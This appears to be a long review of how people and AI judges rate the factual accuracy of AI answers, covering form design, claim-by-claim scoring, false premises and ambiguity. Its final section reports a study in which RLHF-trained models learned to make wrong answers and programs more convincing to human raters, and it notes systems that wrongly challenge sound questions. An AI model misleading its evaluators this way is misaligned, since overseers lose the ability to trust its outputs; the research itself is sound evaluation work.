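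Other features of a form can also shift the results. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language. The share of texts labelled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and so did the predictions of models trained on the labels. Because assignment was random, the form is the likely cause, though judging hate speech depends more on opinion than judging most facts does.

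AI models' labels also depend on the form. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, with three runs of each. Median agreement was 0.91 when the design stayed the same and 0.76 when it changed, though the two figures use different versions of kappa. The models' labels varied more across designs than people's labels had varied across five versions of a form. Repeating one design or labelling more tweets with it won't reveal the bias it introduces, because all the labels share that bias.

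### Does one false sentence sink an answer?

The verdict on a long answer can depend on how much of it has to be right. In research on summaries, a summary usually counts as "faithful" only if the source document supports every sentence, but raters may be less strict.

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human labels follow the strict rule. Five AI judges marked each sentence of a summary as 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported). The researchers then combined the marks in two ways. Taking the lowest mark applies the strict rule, so a summary with marks of 1, 1 and 0 gets 0. Taking the average gives the same summary 0.67. If people apply the strict rule and the AI judges are accurate enough, the human labels should correlate better with the lowest mark than with the average.

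The correlations in the table are for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B. The last column comes from a manual audit of summaries labelled "faithful" even though all five AI judges had rejected at least one sentence.

| Dataset | Main basis of the labels | Correlation with lowest mark | Correlation with average | Judges favouring the average | Rejected sentences that the audit confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
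| AggreFact-CNN | Errors that raters marked | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | Claims or passages that raters marked | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | Sentences or errors that raters marked | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | How the researchers produced each summary | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people's overall labels are more like an average, which they call averaging bias. The correlations are weaker evidence for this bias than they seem.

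No rater produced HaluEval's labels, so its result is not evidence of how people judge. HaluEval took existing summaries as faithful and used ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions. In AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, most labels began as marks on particular errors or sentences, which later researchers converted into one verdict by a strict rule. Those raters had little opportunity to average, which may be why the results on the two datasets are mixed.

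On AggreFact-Other, errors by the AI judges could explain the whole pattern. The average mark has an advantage over the lowest mark when a text is either entirely right or entirely wrong, because the average pools several readings of the same thing, whereas a single false alarm reduces the lowest mark to 0. The researchers labelled a small AggreFact-Other sample and put 96% of it in those two groups. Suppose half of a set of two-sentence texts are wholly supported and half wholly unsupported, people apply the strict rule perfectly, and an AI judge gets 20% of sentences wrong at random. The human labels will then correlate at 0.73 with the average and 0.63 with the lowest mark. That gap is as large as most of those in the study, even though the people in this example do no averaging.

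Zhang and colleagues calculated how accurate the AI judges had to be, but they assumed that one sentence's status is unrelated to the next one's. They also state with 95% confidence that every judge's error rate is below the limit. But in their table, the confidence intervals extend past the limit for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other, even though the estimated rates are below it.

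A small gap between the correlations doesn't rule out averaging by the raters, either. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the correlation with the average was only 0.03 higher even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

The audit is more convincing. Excluding HaluEval, the auditors confirmed that 37 of the 51 rejected sentences were unfaithful, although the summaries containing them had passed as faithful. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear at the top of the league, when the source said the manager was six games from winning the title. Other "errors" were less serious, such as a leftover web link to Manchester United news. The researchers did the audit themselves, though they couldn't see the human labels or the AI verdicts.

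The paper's best test of ordinary human judgement uses two datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, in which people had rated 10,270 summary sentences. An AI model split each sentence into about five smaller claims, and the five judges checked these against the source. Scoring a sentence by the average of its claims' marks beat using the lowest mark in all ten comparisons. All five judges rejected some part of 13.9% of the sentences that people had accepted in TofuEval, and 9.8% in MSumBench. The researchers reviewed ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed an error in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench.

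These figures imply that about one in twenty accepted sentences contains an error that all the judges would catch, though this is a rough estimate based on only 20 reviewed cases. The errors are easy to miss. One sentence stated that a resolution passed with unanimous support, when the source had only "the ayes have it", which means a majority. Another stated that sales-tax collection "increased by 40%", when it had risen to 40% from 32% a year earlier.

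Neither the audit nor the correlations can show whether raters noticed such errors and forgave them or missed them. Suppose raters want to apply the strict rule but overlook each false sentence 40% of the time. They will accept 40% of summaries with one false sentence, 16% of those with two and 6% of those with three, so their labels will track the average even though no rater is averaging. A clearer instruction would help if raters are forgiving errors but do little if they are missing them. Making raters give a verdict on each sentence should help in both cases.

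In either case, an automatic grader that catches every false sentence will disagree with human labels that miss some, and can rank below a more lenient grader.

### Rating claim by claim

The usual remedy is to split an answer into small claims and rate each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined a score on this basis:

FActScore = number of claims that the source supports / number of claims in the answer

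A system's score is the average over the questions it answers. The team tested this score on biographies of 183 people, written by three systems of the time. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into claims, and freelancers corrected the splits. Other freelancers then checked every claim against English Wikipedia and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant".

ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each, and on average 58% of those claims were supported. The figure was 42% for InstructGPT and 71% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. If a single unsupported claim had been enough to fail a whole biography, nearly every biography would have failed, and the three systems would have looked equally bad. Rating each sentence wouldn't have solved this, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

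Raters agreed well on such small units. Two freelancers gave the same label to 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. If both used the three labels at the overall rates, the kappas would be roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. The work cost about $4 per biography, or around 11 cents per claim for ChatGPT.

Raters still made mistakes. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 PerplexityAI claims labelled "not supported" and found that the freelancers had mislabelled three, typically because the fact appeared on a different Wikipedia page from the one about the person. In another case Wikipedia contradicted itself. Five more claims were matters of opinion, although the score's definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim.

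The score also weights every claim equally, so a wrong birthplace counts the same as a wrong cause of death. It does not count what an answer leaves out, so a system can raise its score by writing less.

#### New errors from splitting

An answer can be false even when each of its claims is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley that combines an American football figure with a swimmer of the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim about "Dick Hanley", so the biography can score 100%, although the person it describes never existed. A rater who saw one claim at a time would be very unlikely to notice the error, which a rater reading the whole paragraph might catch.

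Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. A rater can't judge "She won it with her husband" without knowing who won what. Developers therefore rewrite claims to stand alone, but according to *DnDScore* (2024), this can inflate the score. If an answer correctly gives Marie Curie's birthplace, and the rewriting adds "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw" to four other claims, the system may get credit for the birthplace five times. *DnDScore* instead shows the checker the claim before and after rewriting and specifies which part to verify, which would also suit human raters.

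Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also drop qualifiers or hide ambiguity. Shortening "aspirin is safe for most adults" to "aspirin is safe" makes a true claim false. *TriQua* (2026) tries to prevent this by keeping qualifiers attached to the basic fact. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) criticises earlier methods for ignoring ambiguity or assuming that the context can always resolve it. When the context can't, whoever splits the sentence chooses a reading for the rater, who may never know there was another.

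If an answer is split too coarsely, a single piece can still mix supported and unsupported claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that an AI checker tended to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

When current models split an answer into claims, they seem to copy the claims out accurately. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that an AI model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misrepresented the answer, 13 couldn't stand alone, and three were missing. But the researchers compared each claim with the answer it came from, and the Dick Hanley biography would easily pass that test.

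Claim-by-claim rating is therefore better for finding errors in individual claims, while whole-answer rating is better for finding errors in how the claims fit together. A team with the resources could have raters judge the claims first and then answer one question about the whole answer, such as whether it describes a single real person.

### Wording, scales and "cannot tell"

"Is this answer true?" and "Does this answer contain an error?" are logically opposite questions, yet they could produce different scores. Suppose the 30 doubtful members of the lenient panel in the tomato example tend to say "yes" to whatever they are asked. Under the first wording, 27 of them accept the answer, bringing the panel's total to 67. Under the second, the same 27 say it contains an error, and the total who accept it falls to 43. Asking about errors might also make raters check each sentence for one, so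 they would miss fewer errors in long answers. A team could easily test this prediction by giving each wording to a random half of its raters.

The wording of the instructions can also permit the leniency that Zhang and colleagues treat as a bias. The scientists who judged criticisms of papers had to say whether "the main point" was "correct and clearly stated", so a rater who forgave a minor slip was following the instructions. A rejection is harder to interpret, because the criticism may have been wrong or only unclear.

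Most of the evidence on scale length comes from people checking politicians' statements, not AI answers. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), Roitero, Soprano and colleagues had American crowdworkers judge 180 statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated. Ten workers judged each statement on a three-level scale, ten on a six-level scale from "lie" to "true", and ten with a slider from 0 to 100. Each worker used only one scale.

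Roitero and colleagues found that the choice of scale didn't affect the quality of the judgements. On every scale, individual workers agreed little with one another, but their combined verdicts correlated well with the experts' once the researchers had merged neighbouring levels. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) cites similar results for other fine scales. However, *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) cites research showing that coarse scales, such as those with three levels, suit crowdworkers better. Both can be true if individuals can't use fine distinctions reliably but their errors mostly cancel when researchers combine ten people's verdicts. With one or two raters per answer, a coarse scale looks safer.

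The method of combining ratings may matter more than the number of levels. Roitero and colleagues compare two statements, each rated by ten workers on a six-level scale from worst to best. Six workers rate each statement "false", but the other four rate the first statement one level below "false" and the second "true". The most common verdict and the median are "false" for both statements. Only an average, which assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, shows that the second statement did better.

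Verdicts also depend on the pass mark. In one dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, raters scored summaries for consistency from 1 to 5, and later researchers counted a summary as consistent only if every rater gave it a 5. A summary with scores of 5, 5 and 4 therefore failed, though it would have passed if the pass mark had been 4.

When raters have an extra option such as "cannot tell", a system's score can depend on how the answers given that label are counted. In FActScore, raters labelled a claim "irrelevant" when it clearly had nothing to do with the person the biography was about. The score counts these claims against the system. Dropping them from the total, without changing any rater's verdict, would have raised PerplexityAI's score from 71% to about 85%, ChatGPT's from 58% to about 65% and InstructGPT's from 42% to about 49%. PerplexityAI would have gained the most because it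 often copied irrelevant search results.

A team should therefore report how many answers received each option, and decide before rating begins whether "cannot tell" counts as a failure, earns half credit or is excluded. It should also check which raters choose "cannot tell" and on which questions. If raters choose it mainly for difficult questions, excluding those answers makes the test easier.

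### Order, time and access to evidence

The order of items could affect ratings if people tire or adjust their standards as they go. This is a particular risk with long answers, because Min and colleagues found that later claims in a biography were much less accurate than earlier ones for all three systems. A rater who checks an answer from top to bottom will meet most of the errors when their attention is lowest and after a run of true claims. Shuffling the claims would spread the errors out but remove context, so it may be better to shuffle whole answers and limit how many a person rates in one sitting.

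When a form shows two answers side by side, their positions might also affect the verdict. The eight raters who judged how similar two AI answers were saw some pairs again with the answers swapped, and their scores mostly stayed the same. This is only mildly reassuring, because they weren't choosing between the answers, so a habit of favouring the one on the left wouldn't have shown up.

Time limits can be explicit or implied by the pay. Roitero and colleagues paid $1.50 for a background survey, three reasoning puzzles and 11 statements, aiming to pay at least $7.25 an hour. That rate allows about 12 minutes for the whole task, or roughly a minute per statement, including a web search. The only time check was a minimum of two seconds per statement or puzzle, though workers also had to rate an obviously false statement lower than an obviously true one. The *TruthfulQA* team blamed haste for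 many of its outside checkers' mismatches. Tight limits are even riskier when training has taught a model to write wrong answers that look right.

Raters who can look things up should do better than those who rely on memory. Roitero and colleagues required workers to give a web link as evidence for each verdict, and built a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' own pages so that workers couldn't copy the expert verdicts the study was comparing them with. Restricting the sources too tightly causes other errors, as when the FActScore freelancers missed facts on other Wikipedia pages.

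The value of an AI model's help to raters depends on what the model shows them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave people who were fact-checking sentences different parts of an AI assistant's output. People who saw the assistant's verdict with its evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence, tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. People who saw only search results or selected evidence did no worse than without help, and perhaps slightly better. Correct verdicts were useful, and people who saw them with the evidence and reasoning were 86% accurate. Showing two opposing AI outputs, as in a debate, seemed to reduce the over-reliance.

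*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance on 122 difficult items. Seeing an AI model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 items the model had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Overall, accuracy rose by about 10 points, but most of the improvement was on items the model had answered correctly.

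Over-reliance does the most harm when a team is checking an automatic grader, because raters who repeat the grader's mistakes can make it look more accurate than it is. The team should give raters search results or source passages, and hide the grader's verdict until they have recorded their own.

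## How do raters judge answers to questions that contain a false premise?

Someone who asks "How old is the king of France?" assumes that France has a king. It doesn't, so no age can be right, and a rater who sees the answer "65" has to decide whether to label it false. A question like this is misframed, meaning that it rests on a false assumption or is too ambiguous to have a single right answer. Philosophers have disagreed for over a century about how to label a sentence like "The king of France is 65".

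### Is "the king of France is bald" false?

In 1905, Bertrand Russell analysed "the king of France is bald" as three claims: France has a king, it has only one, and he is bald. Because the first claim is false, Russell concluded that the whole sentence is false.

P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that people who say this sentence presuppose that France has a king rather than claim it. They treat it as something everyone already accepts. In his view, if there is no king, the question of whether the sentence is true doesn't arise, so it is neither true nor false. A rater who agreed with him would need a third option in addition to "true" and "false", which would be enough for a rater who agreed with Russell.

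Strawson later conceded that some sentences about the missing king seem plainly false, such as "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France". Abrusán and Szendrői (2013), in *Experimenting with the king of France*, compare several explanations. Strawson's was that this sentence is about the exhibition, and that people hesitate only when a sentence is about the thing that doesn't exist. The linguist Peter Lasersohn thought that people say "false" when they know enough to rule the sentence out, whether or not there is a king. They can reject "The king of France is sitting in this chair" by seeing that the chair is empty. Kai von Fintel, another linguist, argued that people don't need this knowledge, as long as there is something real they could check. They can reject "The king of France is on a state visit to Australia this week" because they could in principle look for him in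 Australia, whereas for "The king of France is bald" there is nothing to check except the king.

Abrusán and Szendrői tested these ideas with what looked like a trivia quiz. Thirty-three native English speakers took part, and all but one finished. They marked each sentence "true", "false" or "can't say". The test sentences mentioned eight things that don't exist, including the Pope's wife, the emperor of Canada and the coral reefs of Brighton.

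People mostly agreed with Russell. They chose "can't say" less than 20% of the time for sentences like "The king of France is bald", and context made no reliable difference to how often they chose "false". But they called "The king of France isn't bald" true only 21% of the time. As the linguists expected, people accepted negated sentences significantly more often when the context gave them something else to check, as in "The king of France is not on a state visit to Australia".

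Someone who calls "The king of France is bald" false in the ordinary sense should call "The king of France isn't bald" true, but most participants didn't. Russell's followers can reply that the second sentence may also mean that France has a king with hair, which is false too. Either way, raters may disagree more about the answer "No" to "Is the king of France bald?" than about "Yes", although both answers accept that there is a king.

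Raters might still use a "misframed" option, even though participants rarely chose "can't say". In a pilot, participants readily chose "can't say" for facts they didn't know, such as whether Croatia was in the European Union, so they may have taken it to mean "I don't know". The researchers avoided the label "neither true nor false", which might have prompted people to check whether the kings existed. Still, "false" seems to be people's default. In standard logic, "every American king is bald" counts as true because there are no American kings and therefore no counterexamples. Yet *Experimenting with every American king* (2023) reports that people who gave such sentences a truth value overwhelmingly chose "false".

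### Four answers to one question

The table shows four possible answers to "How old is the king of France?" under three labelling schemes.

| Answer | True or false | True, false or misframed | What the answer does with the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "65." | False | Misframed | Accepts it |
| "France has no king." | True | True or misframed | Corrects it |
| "France has no king. Its president, Emmanuel Macron, was born in 1977." | True | True or misframed | Corrects it, then answers a related question |
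| "I can't answer that." | Neither fits | Misframed | Unclear |

The two-label scheme works for the first three answers if raters judge as the quiz participants did. The refusal contains no claim about France, so the team needs a rule for it, such as the one in *TruthfulQA* that counts "no comment" as true.

Adding "misframed" to the same list makes the problem worse. The word describes the question, which is the same in every row, so a rater could reasonably pick it all four times. An invented age and a proper correction would then get the same label. If the team excluded misframed items from the score, a system would be neither penalized for making up ages nor rewarded for correcting the user. When "true" and "misframed" both belong in a rater's response set, the choice between them depends on habit.

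It is better to ask separately whether the question is misframed, what the answer does with the premise, and whether the answer's other claims are true. The last question matters most when an answer goes on to help the user, because such an answer adds claims and guesses what the user meant. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" One good answer is that Larry Page and Sergey Brin started Google in 1998. Another is that Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004. A rater whose reference answer mentions only Google might wrongly reject the answer about Facebook.

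### How datasets label false premises

Hu and colleagues avoided the need for a vote by having twenty writers produce 2,365 questions with deliberately false premises. The writers then changed each question as little as possible to remove the false premise. For example, they changed a request to name software developed by Edison to ask about Bill Gates instead. They also explained why each premise was false, and gave two explanations for every question in the test set, which leaves some room for different corrections.

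The premises were meant to be obviously false, but some are debatable. One of the paper's examples is "Why carbon dioxide is composed of oxygen?" A rater could call this premise true because carbon dioxide contains oxygen, or false because the premise leaves out the carbon.

Real users' questions are harder to label, because the people who ask them often believe the premise. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected 8,466 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two raters who had passed a 20-question test independently judged whether the most upvoted reply to each question exposed a false premise. If they disagreed, two validators who understood the task especially well reviewed their work, and a third validator broke any remaining tie. In the final labels, 26% of the questions had a false premise.

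That percentage depends heavily on what counts as a false premise. Yu and colleagues note that Xu, Li and Choi found only 10% on the same forum because they didn't count replies that only partly reject a premise. One user asked how insects survive the winter when they have such short lives, and the reply pointed out that some insects live longer. Whether that question has a false premise depends on whether the user meant all insects or most of them.

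Yu and colleagues also measured how well people could reproduce the finished labels. Two people labelled 186 questions with the top reply and 186 without it, for which they had to search the web instead. Their macro-F1 score was 85.1 with the reply and 70.9 without it. Random guessing scores about 48 on this measure, and perfect labelling scores 100.

This gap doesn't show that the reply made people more accurate about the world. The original raters had based their labels on the same replies, so anyone who saw the reply had the source of the answer key. The errors people made without it are more informative. Yu and colleagues sorted 44 of them by cause:

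| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The question, or what the user assumed, was ambiguous | 15 |
| Sources on the web conflicted | 10 |
| The person failed to find the evidence | 5 |
| The person made a labelling mistake | 5 |
| The official label was wrong | 5 |
| It was debatable whether the premise mattered enough to correct | 4 |

Only 10 of the 44 were clearly the person's fault. Most of the rest came from doubts that more careful work might not remove. For instance, reasonable raters can disagree about whether someone who asks how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies assumes that boards handle daily business, since the user didn't say so.

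Raters also often disagreed about whether a correction was good. When pairs of raters scored written premises and corrections, they agreed 65% of the time on whether the text identified a valid false premise and 63% of the time on the quality of the correction. They agreed 96% of the time on fluency, but that was easy because nearly all the texts were fluent.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, got much better agreement by deciding in advance which premise was false. They reversed German parties' official positions and built the results into loaded questions. One question was whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU, the main centre-right alliance, wanted to replace the euro with a German currency, though it didn't. Raters therefore only had to judge how each answer dealt with the premise, not whether the premise was false.

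Seven raters, including the researchers, sorted answers from three 2024 models into "accommodated" (the answer accepts the misinformation), "rejected" and "imprecise". Their agreement was 0.82 by Fleiss' kappa, but the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.72. These figures are usually close when everyone rates the same answers, so the lower one is safer to rely on. Even 0.72 is good agreement for a judgement about what an answer implies.

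| Model | Accepted | Unclear | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

Which model ranks first depends on whether unclear answers count as passes. If an answer fails only when it accepts the misinformation, Llama passes 69% of the time and GPT-4o 59%. If an answer passes only when it rejects the misinformation, GPT-4o passes 38% of the time and Llama 21%. A true/false form would have forced raters to pass or fail the unclear answers, which made up almost half of Llama's, and readers could not have told from the score which they chose.

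### Checking premises causes false alarms

False premises are less common in everyday chatbot use than in most of these datasets. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, sampled questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. One researcher labelled 100 questions, skipping any they couldn't decide, for example because it needed specialist knowledge. Two people then each labelled 50 of them again. About 13% of the questions had a false premise, and the first and second labels agreed on 85% of the questions.

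Agreement of 85% is weaker than it seems, because most questions have no false premise. If the first and second labels each marked 13 questions as having one, chance would produce about 77% agreement, and kappa would be only about 0.34. Only five or six questions would be marked in both rounds. Agreement on unfiltered questions would probably be lower still, since the first rater had already removed the undecidable ones. The 13% is also a rough estimate, since it comes from only 100 questions, and is compatible with a true rate from 8% to 21%.

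Wang and colleagues used the 13% to compare ways of making AI systems check premises. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5. It gave a 1 to answers that accepted a false premise and a 5 to those that corrected it clearly and explained the correction well. For sound questions, it gave a 5 to answers that treated the question as normal and a 1 to those that wrongly said it contained a false assumption.

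The next table gives average scores for Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, answering questions about cancer without documents to consult. I calculated the averages only from the published score distributions.

| Method | False-premise questions | Sound questions | Weighted for 13% false premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| First decide whether there is a false premise | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
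| Use a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |

The method of first deciding whether a question had a false premise caught nearly all the false premises, but 94% of its answers to sound questions got the lowest score. Given these averages, it would beat direct answering only if more than about 60% of questions had false premises. Almost all of the models, methods and datasets in the study showed the same trade-off.

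Wang and colleagues trace the problem to unreliable fact-checking. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 premises known to be false, but it accepted only 38 of 116 true premises from the sound cancer questions. A checker that rejects most premises, true or false, will score well on a test made up only of false ones. The harm can be avoided, though, since the prompt tuned on both sound and false-premise questions did about as well overall as answering directly.

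The scores for sound questions measure only whether an answer raises unnecessary doubt. A confident answer with the wrong drug dose would still score 5. The study therefore shows that bad premise checking makes systems wrongly challenge users, but it doesn't show that their other facts become less accurate.

Human raters could have the same problem if their instructions tell them to look for false premises. If 13% of questions contain a false premise, and raters catch 90% of those but also flag 15% of the questions without one, more than half of their flags will be wrong. A qualification test for raters should therefore include plenty of questions without false premises.

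People may also differ in how they score the handling of a false premise. To check the AI judge, three graduate students each scored 150 answers, and the researchers compared each student and the judge with the average of the other two students. On false-premise questions, two students were each at least as close to that average as the judge was for 83% of answers, but the third was as close for only 40%. On sound questions, the figures for all three students were between 84% and 89%. Refusals are one obvious source of disagreement. Wang and colleagues' scale gives a refusal 3 out of 5 when the premise is false, whereas Lachenmaier and colleagues counted an admission of ignorance as a full rejection of the misinformation.

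### Questions with more than one reading

A question can also be misframed because it has several right answers and the user seems to expect one. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) built 3,600 questions for *DEEPAMBIGQA*, half of which contain a name that several things share. One asks which films the cast members of *City of God* directed, and the answer depends on whether the user means the 2002 film or the 2011 film with that title.

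Three people checked the dataset's own answers to 90 unambiguous and 90 ambiguous questions. They judged about 91% of each set correct, but the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.774 on the unambiguous questions and 0.534 on the ambiguous ones. Because the share judged correct was almost the same, a difference in how common each verdict was can't explain the lower kappa. If the raters accepted answers at similar rates, these kappas imply that pairs of raters disagreed on about 3.5% of the answers to unambiguous questions and 7.5% of the answers to ambiguous ones.

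Ambiguity may not have caused the whole drop, because the raters' task also changed. For ambiguous questions, they checked the different things that the name could refer to, which spared them some of the work of checking full answers. The figures could also be different for answers written by an AI system.

Linguistic experiments also suggest that ambiguity divides people more than a false premise does. "The king of France" refers to nobody because France has no king, whereas "the film *City of God*" is ambiguous because there are two films with that title. In Thalmann (2025), *Not so squeamish, Your Majesty*, participants gave three-way truth judgements of both kinds of sentence. They judged sentences about nonexistent things much like ordinary false ones. Their judgements of ambiguous sentences differed from those for both true and false sentences, and varied more. Physicians rating HealthBench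 replies likewise disagreed about twice as often when the user's question was vague or lacked context.

Ambiguity is especially awkward for raters because AI systems often answer only one reading of a question. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, gave 71% of the right answers to Ji and colleagues' unambiguous questions but only 48% of those to the ambiguous ones. Suppose a system lists only the films directed by the cast of the 2002 *City of God*. A rater who has that film in mind will mark the list complete, while one who knows that two films have that title will mark it incomplete, though neither has made a factual mistake. If raters record which film they took the user to mean, the team can tell this disagreement from a dispute about the facts.

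### Would the same rater judge the same fact differently?

The cleanest way to test the effect of a false premise would be to show the same raters the same fact under a neutral question and a loaded one. None of the studies above did this with AI answers. In the closest comparisons, researchers asked AI models both kinds of question.

Hu and colleagues asked five models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and all five answered as if tigers lay eggs. When asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, four of them correctly answered no. Lachenmaier and colleagues found a similar gap on party politics. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the false premise in only 38.1% of its answers to loaded questions. Among the facts it got right all six times when asked directly, it rejected the false premise all three times for only 53%. These results show that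 a model can fail to use relevant knowledge it has, but people may behave differently.

The closest test on people is part of Abrusán and Szendrői's quiz, in which the same participants judged "The king of France is bald", which presupposes a king, and "France has a king and he is bald", which states that there is one. They called both false at similar rates, so presupposing the king rather than stating that he exists made little difference. But everyone in the quiz knew that France has no king, and people are more likely to miss a false presupposition when they have never thought about the fact.

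A question in *CREPE* could be used to test whether a false premise makes raters more likely to accept a false answer. The user asks what takes up the 70 gigabytes that seem to be missing from a one-terabyte hard disk. No space is missing; the disk's maker and the computer use different units. Raters could see the false answer "The operating system reserves it" under that question, and "Yes, the operating system reserves it" under the neutral question "Is part of a one-terabyte disk unusable?" Each rater would judge both versions a few weeks apart, in random order, along with pairs of questions without false premises to check whether they had simply become stricter. If raters accepted the false answer more often under the loaded question, the premise would be the likely reason. The effect should be largest for unfamiliar facts, because only the neutral question points the rater to the claim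 that needs checking.

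## Do raters reward correct answers or well-written ones?

Raters reward both correctness and good writing, and an overall score doesn't show how much each contributed. They usually mark an answer down if they notice a false claim. But they seem to notice fewer false claims in confident answers, and a factual error can lower an overall score much less than a refusal to answer does.

### What a factual error costs

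In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different errors count towards an overall score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four AI models of the time and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, repetition and refusals. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

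The researchers kept the groups apart because looking for errors changes how people score. The error checkers also gave overall scores, and in almost every case these followed the errors more closely than the other group's scores did.

A regression then estimated how much the separate group's scores fell when each type of error was present. Refusals lowered scores the most. Factual errors lowered them much less, as did inconsistencies, where a text misrepresented information in the user's request.

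The scorers may have missed factual errors, or noticed them and not minded. They were not told to check facts, only to imagine that they were the user and say how happy they would be with the response.

Noise in the error labels could also make factual errors seem to affect ratings less than they did, because random mistakes in a label push its regression weight towards zero. Agreement on factual errors had an AC1 of only 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals. Two people who each marked a random 16% of texts as containing factual errors would also reach an AC1 of about 0.64.

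Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different request, mainly as an attention check. Raters correctly scored these mismatched texts below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the question it appears under, so the raters' low opinion of the text seems to have influenced their judgements of particular errors, which psychologists call a halo effect.

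The verdicts on factuality are easier to defend. If the request is about a two-litre kettle and the description is of a 1.5-litre one, a rater could reasonably call "this kettle holds 1.5 litres" false. Raters were told to judge facts regardless of the request, but the request determines which kettle "this" refers to.

### Errors in confident answers

In a second experiment, Hosking's team gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, simply or in complex language. Crowdworkers checked the resulting texts for errors. The researchers also labelled 300 of the texts for each kind of error themselves, and used these as "expert" labels. The table leaves out refusals.

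| Style of text | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in them as in the cautious ones. Complex language made no significant difference to the crowdworkers' judgements.

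The researchers' own labels may have been biased, because they expected assertive texts to fool people and could probably recognise one. Their percentages also imply that they labelled only about 60 texts in each style, so 20.3% and 24.6% are probably 12 and 14 texts. This is too few to show that assertive texts contained more errors than ordinary ones. The fall in the crowdworkers' figures from 7.1% to 2.2% is based on several times as many texts, and it would be hard to explain by assertive texts being more accurate.

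Individual crowdworkers probably missed fewer errors than the table suggests. The researchers combined four people's verdicts on each text by majority in the first experiment, and seem to have done the same in the second. A text would therefore count as free of errors if only one person in four noticed an error. The crowdworkers also typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair of texts for seven kinds of error, given that they earned 60p a pair and a median of over £13 an hour.

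### Training a model to win approval

If people accept confident errors, a model trained to win their approval might learn to make its errors more convincing. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a set of answers, and a second AI model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

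*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, an average of 34 per program.

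Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None of the raters knew whether an answer came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct judgements.

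The main measure was the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that raters marked as correct. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | False acceptances before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on arguments of this kind | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 |
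| Reading | Predicted votes from a public chatbot arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 |

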